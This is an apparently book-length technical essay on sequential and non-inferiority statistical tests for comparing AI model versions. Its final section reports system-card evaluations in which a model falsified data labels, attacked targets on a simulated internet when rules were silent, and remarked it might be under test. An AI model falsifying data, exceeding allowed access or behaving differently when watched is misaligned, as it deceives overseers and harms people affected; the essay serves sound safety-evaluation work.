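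The test is certain to end, and even at its slowest it needs fewer decided pairs on average than the fixed test. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that the test never became widely used in medicine because it can go on forever when the true effect lies between the two named values, which overstates the problem.

A single run can still need more than the fixed test's 153 decided pairs. This happens in about one run in five when the true win share is 60%, about one in four when it is 55% and about one in ten when it is 50%. A developer with a limited budget can cap the number of decided pairs and treat any run that reaches the cap as having shown no improvement. The cap cannot raise the false-alarm rate, because it only removes chances to reach the upper limit. It does lower power, by roughly 9 percentage points with a cap of 200 decided pairs and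 2 points with a cap of 300. Running an ordinary test at the cap as a second chance would bring back the problem of repeated looks.

### E-processes: betting against "no difference"

Wald's guarantee depends on stopping when the evidence reaches one of the two limits. Teams often can't promise to do that, because the budget may run out, a manager may need an answer sooner, or a promising result may persuade them to pay for more prompts. An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that stays valid whatever the reason for stopping.

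One way to design a comparison that can stop early is to treat it as a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each prompt, stakes 20% of their current money on the new version at even odds. A win multiplies the money by 1.2, a loss multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie returns the stake. If the versions are equally good, every bet is fair, so the gambler cannot make money on average. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the versions are not equally good.

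The developer declares the new version better once the gambler's money reaches 1/0.05 = 20. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Suppose the versions are equally good and each gambler quits on reaching 20. All the bets are fair, so the average amount at the end is still 1. The amount can never be negative, so if more than 5% of gamblers reached 20, the average would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1. Therefore at most 5% ever reach 20, however long they play. This result is called Ville's inequality. Stopping at some other moment, for any reason, cannot raise the false-alarm rate above 5%, because a false alarm requires the money to have reached 20.

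The multipliers 1.2 and 0.8 are the ratios in Wald's test. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, point out that an e-process of this kind is Wald's test without the lower limit. The missing lower limit also explains why the threshold rises from 16 to 20. In Wald's test, 80% of runs with a true win share of 60% reach the upper limit, so the threshold is 0.80/0.05 = 16. Without a lower limit, practically all of them reach it eventually, so the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20.

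With 120 wins and 80 losses, the gambler ends with 1.2¹²⁰ × 0.8⁸⁰, or about 56, well past the threshold. But the 20% stake happened to be the best one for a 60% win share. The stake never affects the false-alarm rate, but it greatly affects how fast the money grows.

| Bets | Money after 120 wins and 80 losses |
|---|---|
| 20% on the new version | 56 |
| Half the money bet on each version, 20% at a time | 28 |
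| 50% on the new version | 0.001 |
| Khosravi and Huo: equal shares of the money bet at 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50% | 17 |
| Kotawala: money spread evenly over 98 possible win shares from 1% to 99% | 5 |

The second row is a two-sided test, so it would also detect a new version that is worse. The 50% stake is ruinous because each loss halves the money. Khosravi and Huo and Kotawala spread the money over many bets because the true win share is unknown, and this lowers both totals here. Neither total ends above 20, although the ordinary two-sided p-value is 0.006. Either could have passed 20 earlier, which would count. A developer who has already chosen the smallest difference worth detecting can calculate a good stake from the corresponding win share as 2 × win share − 1, which is 20% for a win share of 60%. The developer may also change the stake from prompt to prompt, provided they set it before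 seeing the verdict.

### Why ties can still be dropped

The fixed sign test drops ties because they give no evidence about which version is better. With early stopping, ties also affect when the comparison ends, so we should check that dropping them is still valid. For the e-process, we can prove that it is in three steps.

1. If the versions are equally good, the next prompt gives a win with some probability q, a loss with the same probability q, and a tie with probability 1 − 2q. Nobody needs to know q, and it can differ from prompt to prompt.
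2. A bet of a fraction f multiplies the money on average by q(1 + f) + q(1 − f) + (1 − 2q) × 1. The terms in f cancel, and the rest add up to 1.
3. The bet is therefore fair whatever the tie rate, and the argument for the threshold of 20 holds without change.

If d is the decided rate, a tie has probability 1 − d whether the win share is 50% or 60%, so its likelihood ratio in Wald's test is 1 and it adds 0 to the running total of logarithms. For a win, the ratio is 0.6d/0.5d, and d cancels. The total therefore depends only on the decided pairs, and the chance that a decided pair is a win stays the same however many ties occur. Ties affect only the number of prompts the developer has to pay for.

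*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026), a test of whether models can read stock-price charts, uses an e-process that scores a tie as ½ and bets on the score minus ½. A tie therefore leaves the betting wealth unchanged, which has the same effect as dropping the tie.

Ties carry information only if the conclusion is limited to the questions in a fixed benchmark. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 questions in random order, and after 900 the new version leads by 36. If it were no better over the whole benchmark, it would have to lose the remaining 100 questions by at least 36. Each further tie makes that harder. Khosravi and Huo build this into their bets. With 100 questions left and a stake of 25%, a tie multiplies the money by about 1.14. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) applies an e-process for fixed benchmarks to paired results on HellaSwag, comparing larger and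 smaller models in ten separate groups of questions. The result of such a test doesn't extend to questions outside the benchmark.

### Shuffling the prompts and grouping related ones

The proof assumes that, whatever has happened so far, the next prompt is as likely to give a win as a loss. A sorted test set breaks this assumption. Suppose the set has 1,000 coding prompts, which give 120 wins and 80 losses, followed by 1,000 writing prompts, which give 80 wins and 120 losses. The versions are level overall, and a fixed test on all 2,000 prompts would give that result in any order. But after the coding prompts the gambler has 56 units, and the developer using a sequential test has already announced an improvement.

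The remedy is to shuffle the prompts once, before the run, and record the random seed. The developer should then analyse the verdicts in the shuffled order, not the order in which they arrive, because short and easy tasks finish first when many prompts run in parallel, and the early verdicts will come mostly from them.

A comparison may also stop while some verdicts are still pending. Pocock describes this problem in cancer trials, where a tumour may take weeks to respond and patients continue to enter in the meantime. These patients' results can slightly change the final comparison, or even contradict the decision to stop. A developer can limit the problem by sending prompts in small batches and deciding beforehand that once a stopping limit is reached, the decision stands whatever the late verdicts show.

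Related prompts inflate the false-alarm rate here just as they do in a fixed test, and shuffling them does not solve the problem. If the set contains ten rewordings of each request, the first few verdicts on a request help to predict the others, so the later bets are no longer fair. Wang's solution is to make one bet per group of rewordings, on the average of its ten results, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. In a group-sequential design, the equivalent is to add whole groups of related prompts between looks and use clustered standard errors. A random order is enough only when the conclusion is confined to a fixed benchmark, because it then concerns only the total result on those particular items.

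### Why an early winner looks too good

A comparison that stops early for success has usually stopped on a lucky streak, so it exaggerates the difference between the versions. With Pocock's limits, a new version needs at least 34 wins in 50 decided pairs to pass the first look, which is a win share of 68% and a net difference of 7.2 points. If the true difference is 4 points, every comparison that stops there exaggerates it by at least 80%. O'Brien and Fleming's limits make such early stops rare, but passing at the halfway look still takes a measured difference of 6 points. In Wald's test, a run that ends in success at 50 decided pairs has at least 35 wins. *SNOOP* (2006), a program that teaches the dangers of peeking at data, demonstrates the same exaggeration with ordinary tests.

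The limits still control how often the developer is wrong about which version is better. Measuring the improvement again on fresh prompts corrects the estimate of its size, as it does for a winner picked from several candidates.

The alternative is a *confidence sequence*, an interval that the developer can recalculate after every prompt and that contains the true value at all times with 95% probability. It consists of every win share that an e-process has not yet ruled out. Spreading the bets evenly over all win shares, much as Kotawala does, gives an interval of about 48% to 71% for the running example, compared with 53% to 67% for the ordinary interval. The confidence sequence includes 50%, which is consistent with the total of only 5 units in the table above.

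### What the freedom to stop costs

For a given maximum number of prompts, a test that allows early stopping has less power than a single test at the end. With 200 decided pairs and a true win share of 60%, a one-sided sign test detects the difference 86% of the time. The e-process with the ideal 20% stake reaches 20 within those 200 pairs in about 76% of runs, and a less suitable stake lowers that percentage.

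Kotawala measured the effect of the anytime-valid threshold on the leaderboard comparisons described earlier. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, it multiplied the number of questions needed for 80% power by 2.15. The number of unresolved gaps rose from 11 to 14 out of 40 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and from 4 to 5 out of 9 on MMLU-Pro.

The fifth gap on MMLU-Pro is between Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, with 1,680 questions favouring the first and 1,454 the second. The formula in the appendix of Kotawala's paper gives about 79 for these counts, which is above the anytime-valid threshold of 20, although Kotawala writes that the data fail to cross it. Only the size of the benchmark falls short, because 2.15 times the 5,787 questions needed for a fixed test is about 12,440, slightly more than MMLU-Pro has. If the questions are treated as unrelated, someone who had watched this comparison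 with Kotawala's e-process could have declared Reflection-70B better.

Kotawala also simulated how many questions the e-process needs when a difference exists. On average it stopped after 1.84 to 2.32 times as many questions as a fixed test planned for 80% power, but it found the difference in 97% to 100% of runs. A fixed test with 97% to 99% power would also need 1.9 to 2.3 times as many questions as one with 80%.

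Khosravi and Huo are more optimistic. When they looked at results only once, at a planned point halfway through the benchmark or later, their method lost little power compared with tests designed for a single look. This is probably partly because their bets account for a benchmark having a limited number of questions, while Kotawala's calculation assumes an endless supply. However, *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that comparing two models of similar ability may take almost the full set of questions.

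E-processes also tend to be stricter than necessary. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) reports a simulation with 100 looks at the data and no real difference. An ordinary test gave false alarms in 37.6% of studies and an e-process in 2.2%, less than half of the permitted 5%. Group-sequential designs use the full 5%. Brannath and Fischer show that the two approaches are formally equivalent, because one can rewrite a group-sequential design as a series of bets that ends with either exactly 20 units or nothing.

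That rewriting also shows that the unused part of the 5% is what lets a developer extend a comparison. A developer whose group-sequential comparison narrowly fails at its last look is like a gambler with no money left to bet. The developer has to accept the result, because adding another 500 prompts would be an unplanned extra look. With an e-process that stands at 17, the developer can run more prompts and continue from 17.

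O'Brien and Fleming's limits are the best default for a release decision with a known budget, because a few planned looks at the data barely increase the sample size needed. Wald's test suits a team that screens many versions and wants to discard the poor ones quickly. An e-process is worth the extra data it needs when nobody can say in advance how often people will look or when the data will end, as on a public leaderboard.

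Comparing several versions at once requires a correction here too. With ten candidates and one old version, Bonferroni's rule raises the e-process threshold from 20 to 200 for each candidate. For a complete ranking, Khosravi and Huo start with every possible order of the models, including ties (545,835 orders for eight models), and discard an order once the bets against it average 20 units. The developer can stop running a model once its place is clear enough, for instance when every remaining order puts it outside the top three, and spend the rest of the budget on the models that are still close.

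## What early stopping has saved in practice

Published savings from early stopping range from nothing to more than 90%, depending mostly on how far apart the versions were and how large a fixed test the researchers used for comparison. Researchers got most of these figures by replaying existing results in order and noting where a sequential test would have stopped. Among the cases below, only the developers of the chess engine Stockfish rely on early stopping every day.

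### Large gaps end quickly and small ones do not

Arviv and colleagues replayed stored answers from the Open VLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that answer questions about images. Their benchmark combines six datasets with about 14,400 questions, and a model's score is the plain average of its accuracies on the six datasets. They compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. For each pair, they applied Pocock's limits after 600 questions and after every further 100, and stopped once the difference was significant.

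Pairs of models more than 2 points apart usually needed 40% of the questions or fewer. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically used all the questions and still showed no significant difference. About a quarter of the 1,000 pairs ended that way. Near-equal pairs finished much sooner when a second rule ended the comparison once the models were shown to be within 2 points of each other. In a test closer to a release decision, one model had to beat another by at least 2 points, and the comparison also ended when that became unlikely. This test used 63% of the questions on average over 100 pairs from the top 15 models.

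Robot researchers have a stronger reason to stop early, because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test for comparing two *policies*, the trained controllers that turn camera images into movements. STEP starts from a significance level and a maximum number of trials. Before the first trial, a program works out which combinations of successes for the two policies justify stopping at each point. It lets the risk of a false alarm build up evenly, so with a 5% level and a maximum of 500 trials, the risk can reach at most 1% by the hundredth trial. The program includes as many stopping combinations as that limit allows.

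| Task | Success rates | Trials available for each side | STEP stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Spoon on towel (simulated) | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 |
| Eggplant in basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking a cube (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |
| Carrot on plate, first comparison | 59% and 68% | 100 | undecided |
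| Carrot on plate, second comparison | 68% and 76% | 100 | undecided |

(The spill task and the first carrot comparison test one policy under two sets of conditions, but the statistics are the same.)

Most model developers would welcome a gap of 8 or 9 points, but here 100 trials per side were not enough to confirm it. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a maximum of 500 trials would be needed if the true success rates were those observed. Setting a high maximum adds few trials when the gap turns out to be large. For the towel, raising the maximum from 50 to 200 and then 500 moved the stopping point only from 19 trials to 21 and then 23.

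### What the savings are compared with

Much of the reported saving probably reflects the size of the benchmark, because any sequential test looks good next to a fixed test that is far too large. On a benchmark scored by plain accuracy, with a decided rate of 20%, a fixed test needs about 3,920 questions to detect a 2-point difference. That is 27% of 14,400, so a developer who had planned the sample size would have saved 73% of the questions without looking at any result early. The real requirement would be higher, since the leaderboard averages six accuracies, and this average is noisier than plain accuracy because a small dataset counts as much as a large one. For the same reason, the last 6,400 questions hardly helped, narrowing the confidence interval for a single model's score from 2.9 points to 2.7.

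A baseline can also be too small. Arviv and colleagues compared their adaptive method with a fixed sample of 1,200 questions, 200 from each dataset. The fixed sample separated 55% of the pairs and the adaptive method 76%. But the adaptive method could use all 14,400 questions, twelve times as many, so the extra pairs it separated are evidence for using more data, not for checking the data repeatedly. The adaptive method's advantage is that it uses the extra questions only on the pairs that need them. A fairer baseline would have given every pair the adaptive method's average number of questions.

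Snyder and colleagues made a harder comparison, between STEP and two earlier sequential tests. Over the three simulated tasks, STEP stopped after a total of 392 trials per policy, compared with 554 for an e-process test by Turner and Grünwald and 578 for a method by Lai. A version of Wald's test that was given the true success rates in advance, which no real evaluator has, took 289. The saving of "up to 32%" in the abstract matches the comparison with Lai's total; against Turner and Grünwald's test, the saving is 29%. Most of the saving comes from the cube task, where both success rates are close to zero and Lai's normal approximation works badly. On the eggplant task, Lai's method stopped slightly sooner than STEP, at 125 trials.

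Each of those totals comes from one set of recorded trials. Snyder and colleagues also ran 5,000 simulations for each of 45 pairs of success rates and found the same weaknesses in the competing methods. The e-process lost power when the gap was only 10 percentage points, and Lai's method was slow when success rates were far from 50%.

A fixed test would have needed about 17 to 22 trials per policy to detect the towel gap with 80% power, depending on whether it was one-sided or two-sided. STEP stopped after 19. So it did no better than a well-planned fixed test, but planning that test would have required guessing beforehand that the gap was 36 points. I think the main practical benefit of a sequential test is that it depends less on guessing the size of the difference correctly.

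The same reasoning helps explain the largest saving claimed for language-model agents. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that Wald's test cut the number of runs by 78% in each of three scenarios, although its introduction gives an expected saving of about 50%. In the running example, Wald's test saves 71% of the decided pairs if the true win share is 70% and 83% if it is 40%, but only 38% if it is 60%, the share the test was designed for. A saving of 78% therefore suggests that the agents were clearly better or clearly worse than the standard they had to meet.

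### How Stockfish accepts or rejects a change

Stockfish is an open-source chess engine, and its contributors propose small changes to the code. A system called Fishtest plays each changed version against the current one on volunteers' computers. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the system decides between the two versions with a generalised form of Wald's test, which estimates the unknown quantities, such as the spread of results, from the games.

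Each test compares two possible gains in strength, for instance 0.5 and 2.5 points on a version of the Elo scale. The change passes if the running total of evidence reaches 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. These limits keep each kind of error at about 5%.

A change that passes the first test, which uses fast games with 10 seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move, then faces a second test that allows six times as long. A change exactly as strong as the lower named value in both stages passes both about once in 400 attempts (0.05 × 0.05), while one at the higher value passes both about 90% of the time. The second stage also reduces the risk from repeated attempts. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* allows four or five tries at an idea, to limit the chances of a version passing by luck. Five independent tries at the lower strength would produce at least one pass 23% of the time with one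 stage, and about 1.2% with two.

Contributors can watch the results, but the January 2026 edition of Stockfish's *Creating my first test* tells them never to stop a standard test by hand unless they find a critical bug very early. Most model developers have no such rule and have to rely on their own restraint to avoid acting on interim results.

Changes that simplify the engine's code get an easier test, in which the two named strengths are −1.75 and 0.25. Such a change can pass without making the engine better, provided the games give strong enough evidence against a loss of 1.75. This is a sequential form of the non-inferiority test, and it can still take many games to show that two versions are nearly equal. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20250830-1312* (2025) records a simplification of the code for detecting stalemate that took 191,520 fast games and 212,934 slow ones to pass. Across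 all those games, the simplified version won 76 more than it lost.

A sequential test can also run for a long time if the Elo gains it compares are poorly chosen. In *SPRT questions*, Blass quotes an older Fishtest test of 0 against 4.5 Elo that was still undecided after 233,707 games, with 38,339 wins and 37,483 losses. The running total stood at 0.72, close to its starting value. A single fixed test on those games would have given z = 3.1, strong evidence of an improvement. The true gain seems to have been roughly halfway between 0 and 4.5 Elo, where Wald's test is slowest. A developer who would be happy with a small improvement should set the higher of the two values to a small gain.

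The Stockfish project also accounts for the exaggerated gains of early winners. It warns that the estimated gains of changes that passed are biased and typically add up to more than the gain the engine shows later, so it measures progress in separate matches against a fixed release. For comparing collections of opening positions, where the aim is to measure how well each works, the project's FAQ recommends a fixed number of games and calls sequential tests "a waste of resources".

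### Why Stockfish scores games in pairs

About 68% of the games in the test that Blass quotes were draws. Two strong engines that differ by one small change play almost alike and rarely make a mistake bad enough to lose. Testers can reduce the number of draws by starting each game from a prepared opening that favours one side, but then the winner is often just the engine that was given the better side. Fishtest therefore has the engines play each opening twice, with colours reversed. An opening serves the same purpose as a prompt in a comparison of models, because it gives both versions the same problem.

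Fishtest used to score each game as if it were independent of the others. Michel (2019) and another contributor to the forum discussion *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* found that an engine that does well from one side of an opening tends to do worse from the other. This made the results 12% to 17% less variable than they would be if the games were independent. The reduction was 12% for both successive and distant versions of Stockfish, which suggests that it comes from the openings and not from closely related engines playing similar games.

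Fishtest now sorts each pair of games into five categories, from two losses to two wins. According to Stockfish's documentation, this is a substantial saving over counting wins, draws and losses. The documentation gives no figure, but published results are enough to calculate one. Pollock's *Ptnml(0-2)* cites a change that passed the slow test after 184,664 games, or 92,332 pairs.

| Scoring | Wins | Losses | Ties | z |
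|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single games | 49,933 | 49,344 | 85,387 | 1.87 |
| Pairs of games | 18,683 | 18,088 | 55,561 | 3.10 |

(The test chose its own stopping point, so neither z gives a valid p-value, but the two can be compared with each other.)

In 31,145 of the tied pairs, each engine won once. Those pairs make up 63% of the games that had a winner, but they contain no evidence about which engine is better. Single-game scoring counts them as 31,145 wins and 31,145 losses, which adds noise without changing the lead. Single-game scoring would need about 2.7 times as many games to reach the same z. That is far more than the 2019 figures of 12% to 17% would suggest, probably because the project came to prefer openings that favour one side more strongly. Using all five categories gives z = 3.04, about the same as a simple sign test on the pairs, since only 216 pairs ended in two wins for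 the same engine.

So pairing can save as much as early stopping, and the other studies seem not to have used it. STEP counts each policy's successes separately. Arviv and colleagues divide the difference between two models by the square root of a "pooled variance" over the number of questions, and their paper never mentions paired differences. Pooling normally means averaging the two models' variances, which ignores the pairing. Taken literally, the formula also omits the factor of 2 needed for two independent scores. The two omissions cancel only if the correlation between the models' results is 0.5. At higher correlations the test is stricter than necessary, and at lower ones it produces too many false alarms. A developer who adopts the method should use the variance of the paired differences instead.

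Stockfish also states its two strengths in *normalised* Elo, which divides the difference by the noise. The expected length of a test then depends only on the two named values, whatever the share of draws. For paired judgments, the equivalent is the net difference divided by the square root of the decided rate, which is 0.04/√0.20 = 0.089 in the running example. This ratio is useful for scheduling, because two comparisons with the same ratio need about the same number of prompts. It is a poor unit for deciding what is worth detecting, because customers notice the net difference.

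### Choosing the next question

A sequential test could save still more by asking the most informative questions first. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) try this for a single model's accuracy in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*. A developer comparing two versions could likewise begin with prompts on which they are likely to differ.

Their method predicts, from earlier models' results, how likely the new model is to answer each question correctly. It updates the predictions after every answer and stops when a confidence sequence for the model's accuracy is narrower than a chosen width, from 5 to 15 percentage points. They build the sequence in two ways. One bets against each possible accuracy, much like the e-processes described earlier. The other takes each possible accuracy, finds the set of probabilities closest to the predictions that is consistent with it, and compares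 how well the two sets fit each answer.

Hsu and Shekhar tested these methods on simulated models answering 500 questions from MMLU-Pro. They covered five situations, with average accuracies from 16% to 94%, and some of the simulated models resembled the earlier models more than others. They report stopping times only as curves, so there is no single figure for the saving. In the tests that used predictions, each curve is averaged over 16 runs. Picking questions at random, combined with betting, was competitive in all five situations, though no way of choosing questions was best in all of them.

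Clever selection helps less than hoped, partly because its predictions can be wrong. The intervals narrowed more slowly when the new model differed more from the earlier ones. Selection also makes some questions very unlikely to be asked. These questions carry a large weight when they do come up, so the betting method has to bet cautiously. The paper is preliminary and uses synthetic data, so it doesn't rule out a better way to select questions. For now, a shuffled order is a sensible choice, and it needs no results from earlier models.

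### When stopping early pays

For comparisons of model versions, the saving is usually smaller than these headlines. Suppose the developer in the running example applies O'Brien and Fleming's limits after 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 prompts, and also gives up at 500 unless the new version is ahead. With a fifth of prompts decided, the average length is:

| True win share | Average number of prompts |
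|---|---|
| 40% | 510 |
| 50% | 730 |
| 55% | 870 |
| 60% | 810 |
| 70% | 510 |

A fixed test needs a sample of about 980, and early stopping reduces that by between a tenth and a half. The saving is smallest when the new version is only slightly better, which is probably the most common case for a mature product.

Whether a saving of a fifth matters depends on the price of each run. Bhardwaj ran 7,605 agent trials for $227, or about 3 cents each. At that price, running both versions on 1,000 prompts costs about $60, and early stopping saves $12. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run by a frontier agent at $5 to $15. The same comparison would then cost $10,000 to $30,000, and early stopping would save $2,000 to $6,000, enough to justify some extra effort.

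Testing in batches to allow early stopping can also take longer. If a developer can send all 1,000 prompts at once and grade them against an answer key within ten minutes, running four batches with a test after each could take up to four times as long. In that situation, it is better to run all the prompts and test once.

Stopping early saves money on human ratings, because people read answers one at a time and charge for each. Only the rating, which is the expensive part, needs to be sequential. A developer can generate all the answers in parallel, shuffle them, and send them to the raters in batches until the verdicts reach a stopping limit.

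Fishtest combines early stopping with parallel computing, running tests on tens of thousands of processor cores, according to the Stockfish project. Volunteers' machines report results every eight games and can move on to the next proposal in the queue when a test ends. Stopping early is useful there because another test is always waiting. A team with idle machines and only one comparison to run gains nothing from freeing machines early.

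Early stopping is also attractive during training, when a team may have a queue of hundreds of saved versions, most of them not worth a full evaluation. In one replay, Arviv and colleagues evaluated each of 206 models only until its score was known to within 2 points, which took half of all the questions. Dropping any model that scored below 60 points removed 86 models early and reduced the total to 30% of the questions.

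Near-equal versions are the hardest case, and the developer should decide beforehand how to handle them. If a new version that is no more than 2 points worse is good enough, the developer can set a non-inferiority margin so that the comparison can end in success. This takes about 1,900 prompts in a single test at a decided rate of 20%, for an interval of 2 points either side of zero, and more with repeated looks. If only a real improvement justifies switching, a futility rule lets the developer stop halfway. With neither rule, the developer will probably use every prompt in the budget and may still have no answer.

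## Comparing versions on rare or harmful behaviour

Before replacing an old version, a developer also needs to know whether the new one causes harm more often, for instance by helping with fraud, deleting files without permission or giving dangerous advice to someone in crisis. Such failures are rare, so both versions behave acceptably on nearly every prompt and almost every paired judgment is a tie. A prompt counts as a win for the new version if only the old version fails on it, and as a loss if only the new version fails.

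### How many prompts a rare failure takes

Suppose the old version gives a harmful answer to 0.5% of prompts, and the developer hopes new training has halved this rate. On 1,000 prompts, the old version gives about five harmful answers. Even if the new version avoided all five and added none, five decided pairs are too few for a significant result in the two-sided exact test.

The number of prompts needed depends on whether the two versions fail on the same ones. If their failures are unrelated, nearly every failure produces a decided pair, so the decided rate is about 0.75%. If the new version's failures are a subset of the old one's, as when a patch fixes some failures and causes none, the decided rate is only 0.25% and every decided pair is a win. Connor's formula gives these requirements:

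| Fall in failure rate | Unrelated failures | New failures a subset of the old |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 2.5% | 910 | 310 |
| 0.5% to 0.25% | 9,400 | 3,100 |
| 0.05% to 0.025% | 94,200 | 31,400 |

Each comparison yields about 70 decided pairs in the middle column and about 8 in the last, so failures that are ten times rarer take ten times as many prompts. The formula is an approximation, but it works even with 8 decided pairs. The exact test needs at least six wins and no losses, which 3,100 prompts produce about 79% of the time.

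Pairing barely reduces the sample size needed when the two versions' failures are unrelated. A retrained model probably falls somewhere between the two columns. A small pilot cannot show where, because 200 prompts produce one failure on average, so it is safer to plan for unrelated failures.

### What it means to find no failures

If a version fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that it gets through N prompts without failing is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. No failures in 3,000 prompts therefore shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. An assistant that answers 100,000 requests a month could still give up to 100 harmful answers each month.

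Developers publish results like this in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by two outside evaluators. Apollo Research counted how often a model falsified data labels in a simulated research task. In a security exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often Astra attacked targets on a simulated internet. The intervals below are calculated from the published counts.

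| Test | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified labels, GPT-5.6 Sol (the previous version) | 36 of 100 | 36% | 27% to 46% |
| Falsified labels, Astra | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| Falsified labels, Astra, told of the harm this would do | 0 of 20,000 | 0% | below 0.015% |
| Attacks, rules silent about internet access | 60 of 499 | 12% | 9% to 15% |
| Attacks, rules more explicitly against internet access | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.4% |

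A hundred runs were enough to estimate the old version's 36% failure rate, but a hundred runs of Astra would probably have contained no failures. The intervals apply only to the situations tested, so Apollo's 20,000 runs without a failure put a tight upper limit on the rate of falsified labels in that one scenario but don't limit the rate of other kinds of deception. Apollo also found that Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and concluded that the low rates are not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

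### Why "no significant difference" does not establish safety

Now suppose the failure rate has doubled, from 0.25% to 0.5%. With 1,000 prompts and unrelated failures, the two-sided exact test detects this only about 7% of the time. A developer who treats "no significant regression" as a pass would approve the worse version in about 93% of comparisons. Developers using this rule also have an incentive to test less, because a worse version is more likely to pass on a smaller test set.

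Some published comparisons are too small to detect even a large change. On a set of difficult prompts about extremism, the share of acceptable answers fell from 100% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 92.5% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.5 system card that regressions were not statistically significant in most categories. The extremism scores in that card and the next all fit a set of 53 prompts. If the set was that size, GPT-5.5 failed on four prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on none. The exact test then gives p = 0.125, so a rise in failures from 0% to 7.5% could not have been significant.

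### A paired test for "not meaningfully worse"

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and the developer has to collect enough evidence to reject that hypothesis, so a version tested on too few prompts fails.

Medical researchers use this test when each patient receives both treatments. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which stroke patients have one ward round by video link and one in person on the same day. The aim is to find out whether the doctor's assessment is correct almost as often by video as at the bedside.

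The standard statistic comes from Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*. With N prompts and a margin Δ, it is

$$Z = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses} + N\Delta}{\sqrt{N\,[\,2q - \Delta(1+\Delta)\,]}}$$

Here q is the best estimate of the loss rate on the assumption that the new version is worse by exactly Δ. It is the larger solution of

$$2N q^2 - \left[\text{wins} + \text{losses} + (2N - \text{wins} + \text{losses})\Delta\right] q + \text{losses} \times \Delta(1+\Delta) = 0$$

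The new version passes at the one-sided 5% level if Z is above 1.645. With a margin of zero, the statistic is the same as McNemar's. In large samples with a small margin, the denominator is close to the square root of the number of decided pairs.

If the two versions are in fact equally safe, the number of prompts needed is approximately

$$N = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times \text{decided rate}}{\Delta^2}$$

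With a margin of 0.5 points, a decided rate of 2% and 80% power, the test needs about 4,950 prompts. (Two equally safe versions with a decided rate of 2% must each fail on at least 1% of prompts, so these prompts are harder than those in the first example.) If the new version is really 0.1 points worse, the test needs about 7,700 prompts to give it the same chance of passing.

Suppose the new version wins on 47 of 4,950 prompts and loses on 52. Then Z is 1.94, and the new version passes. With 45 wins and 54 losses, Z is 1.55, and the new version fails. The ordinary sign test finds no significant difference in either case (p is about 0.7 and 0.4), so it can't be used to distinguish an adequate result from an inadequate one.

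Tango's formula is most useful when there are few decided pairs. In one of Tango's simulations, the new treatment was worse by exactly the 10-point margin and did not do better than the old one on any patient. Such a treatment should pass a 5% test in at most 5% of trials. With 30 patients, the pass rate was 18.7% for two earlier tests and 4.4% for Tango's. With 80 patients, the rates were 8.7% and 3.6%.

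Tango's test also works when there are no decided pairs. Z is then √(NΔ/(1 − Δ)), so a version passes with a 0.5-point margin after 539 prompts. The rule of three is slightly stricter, requiring about 600. But if the prompts are so easy that neither version fails, almost any new version will pass. Kassis had a similar problem testing whether a file about an expert changed an agent's engineering work. The tests ruled out a ten-point loss in the share of planted faults that the agent found. But the agent already found 95% to 97% of them without the file, so the tasks could not show whether the file helped with harder decisions. To check that a safety test can detect harm, a developer can include an older version known to be unsafe and confirm that it fails.

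Missing verdicts can also make a version look safer than it is. A judge model may refuse to grade an answer because it is harmful, which removes the pairs that matter most. Hengelbrock and colleagues note that analysing only complete pairs gives biased results when missingness depends on the outcome, and their own method for using incomplete pairs assumes no such dependence. A cautious developer can repeat the test, counting every missing verdict on the new version as a failure.

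### Who should set the margin

For the assistant with 100,000 requests a month, a margin of 0.5 points allows up to 500 additional failures a month. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025) reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each of them sent one request a week, the same margin would allow up to 2.5 million additional failures a week. Such a margin may be tolerable for needless refusals, but not for instructions that help someone hurt themselves. Testing against a margin of 0.05 points takes about 49,500 prompts when the decided rate is 0.2%.

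People responsible for safety should set the margin before anyone sees the results, with advice from specialists in the harm concerned and, for severe harms, from people outside the company. The team that built the new version should not set it, because that team wants the version to ship and a wide margin makes that easier. As a starting point, the safety staff can divide the number of additional failures they would accept in a month by the number of monthly requests.

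Declines within the margin can also add up over successive releases. With 4,950 prompts, a version that is 0.2 points worse than its predecessor passes about 44% of the time, and ten such releases would add 2 points to the failure rate. Comparing every candidate with a fixed reference version as well as with its predecessor would reveal the accumulated decline.

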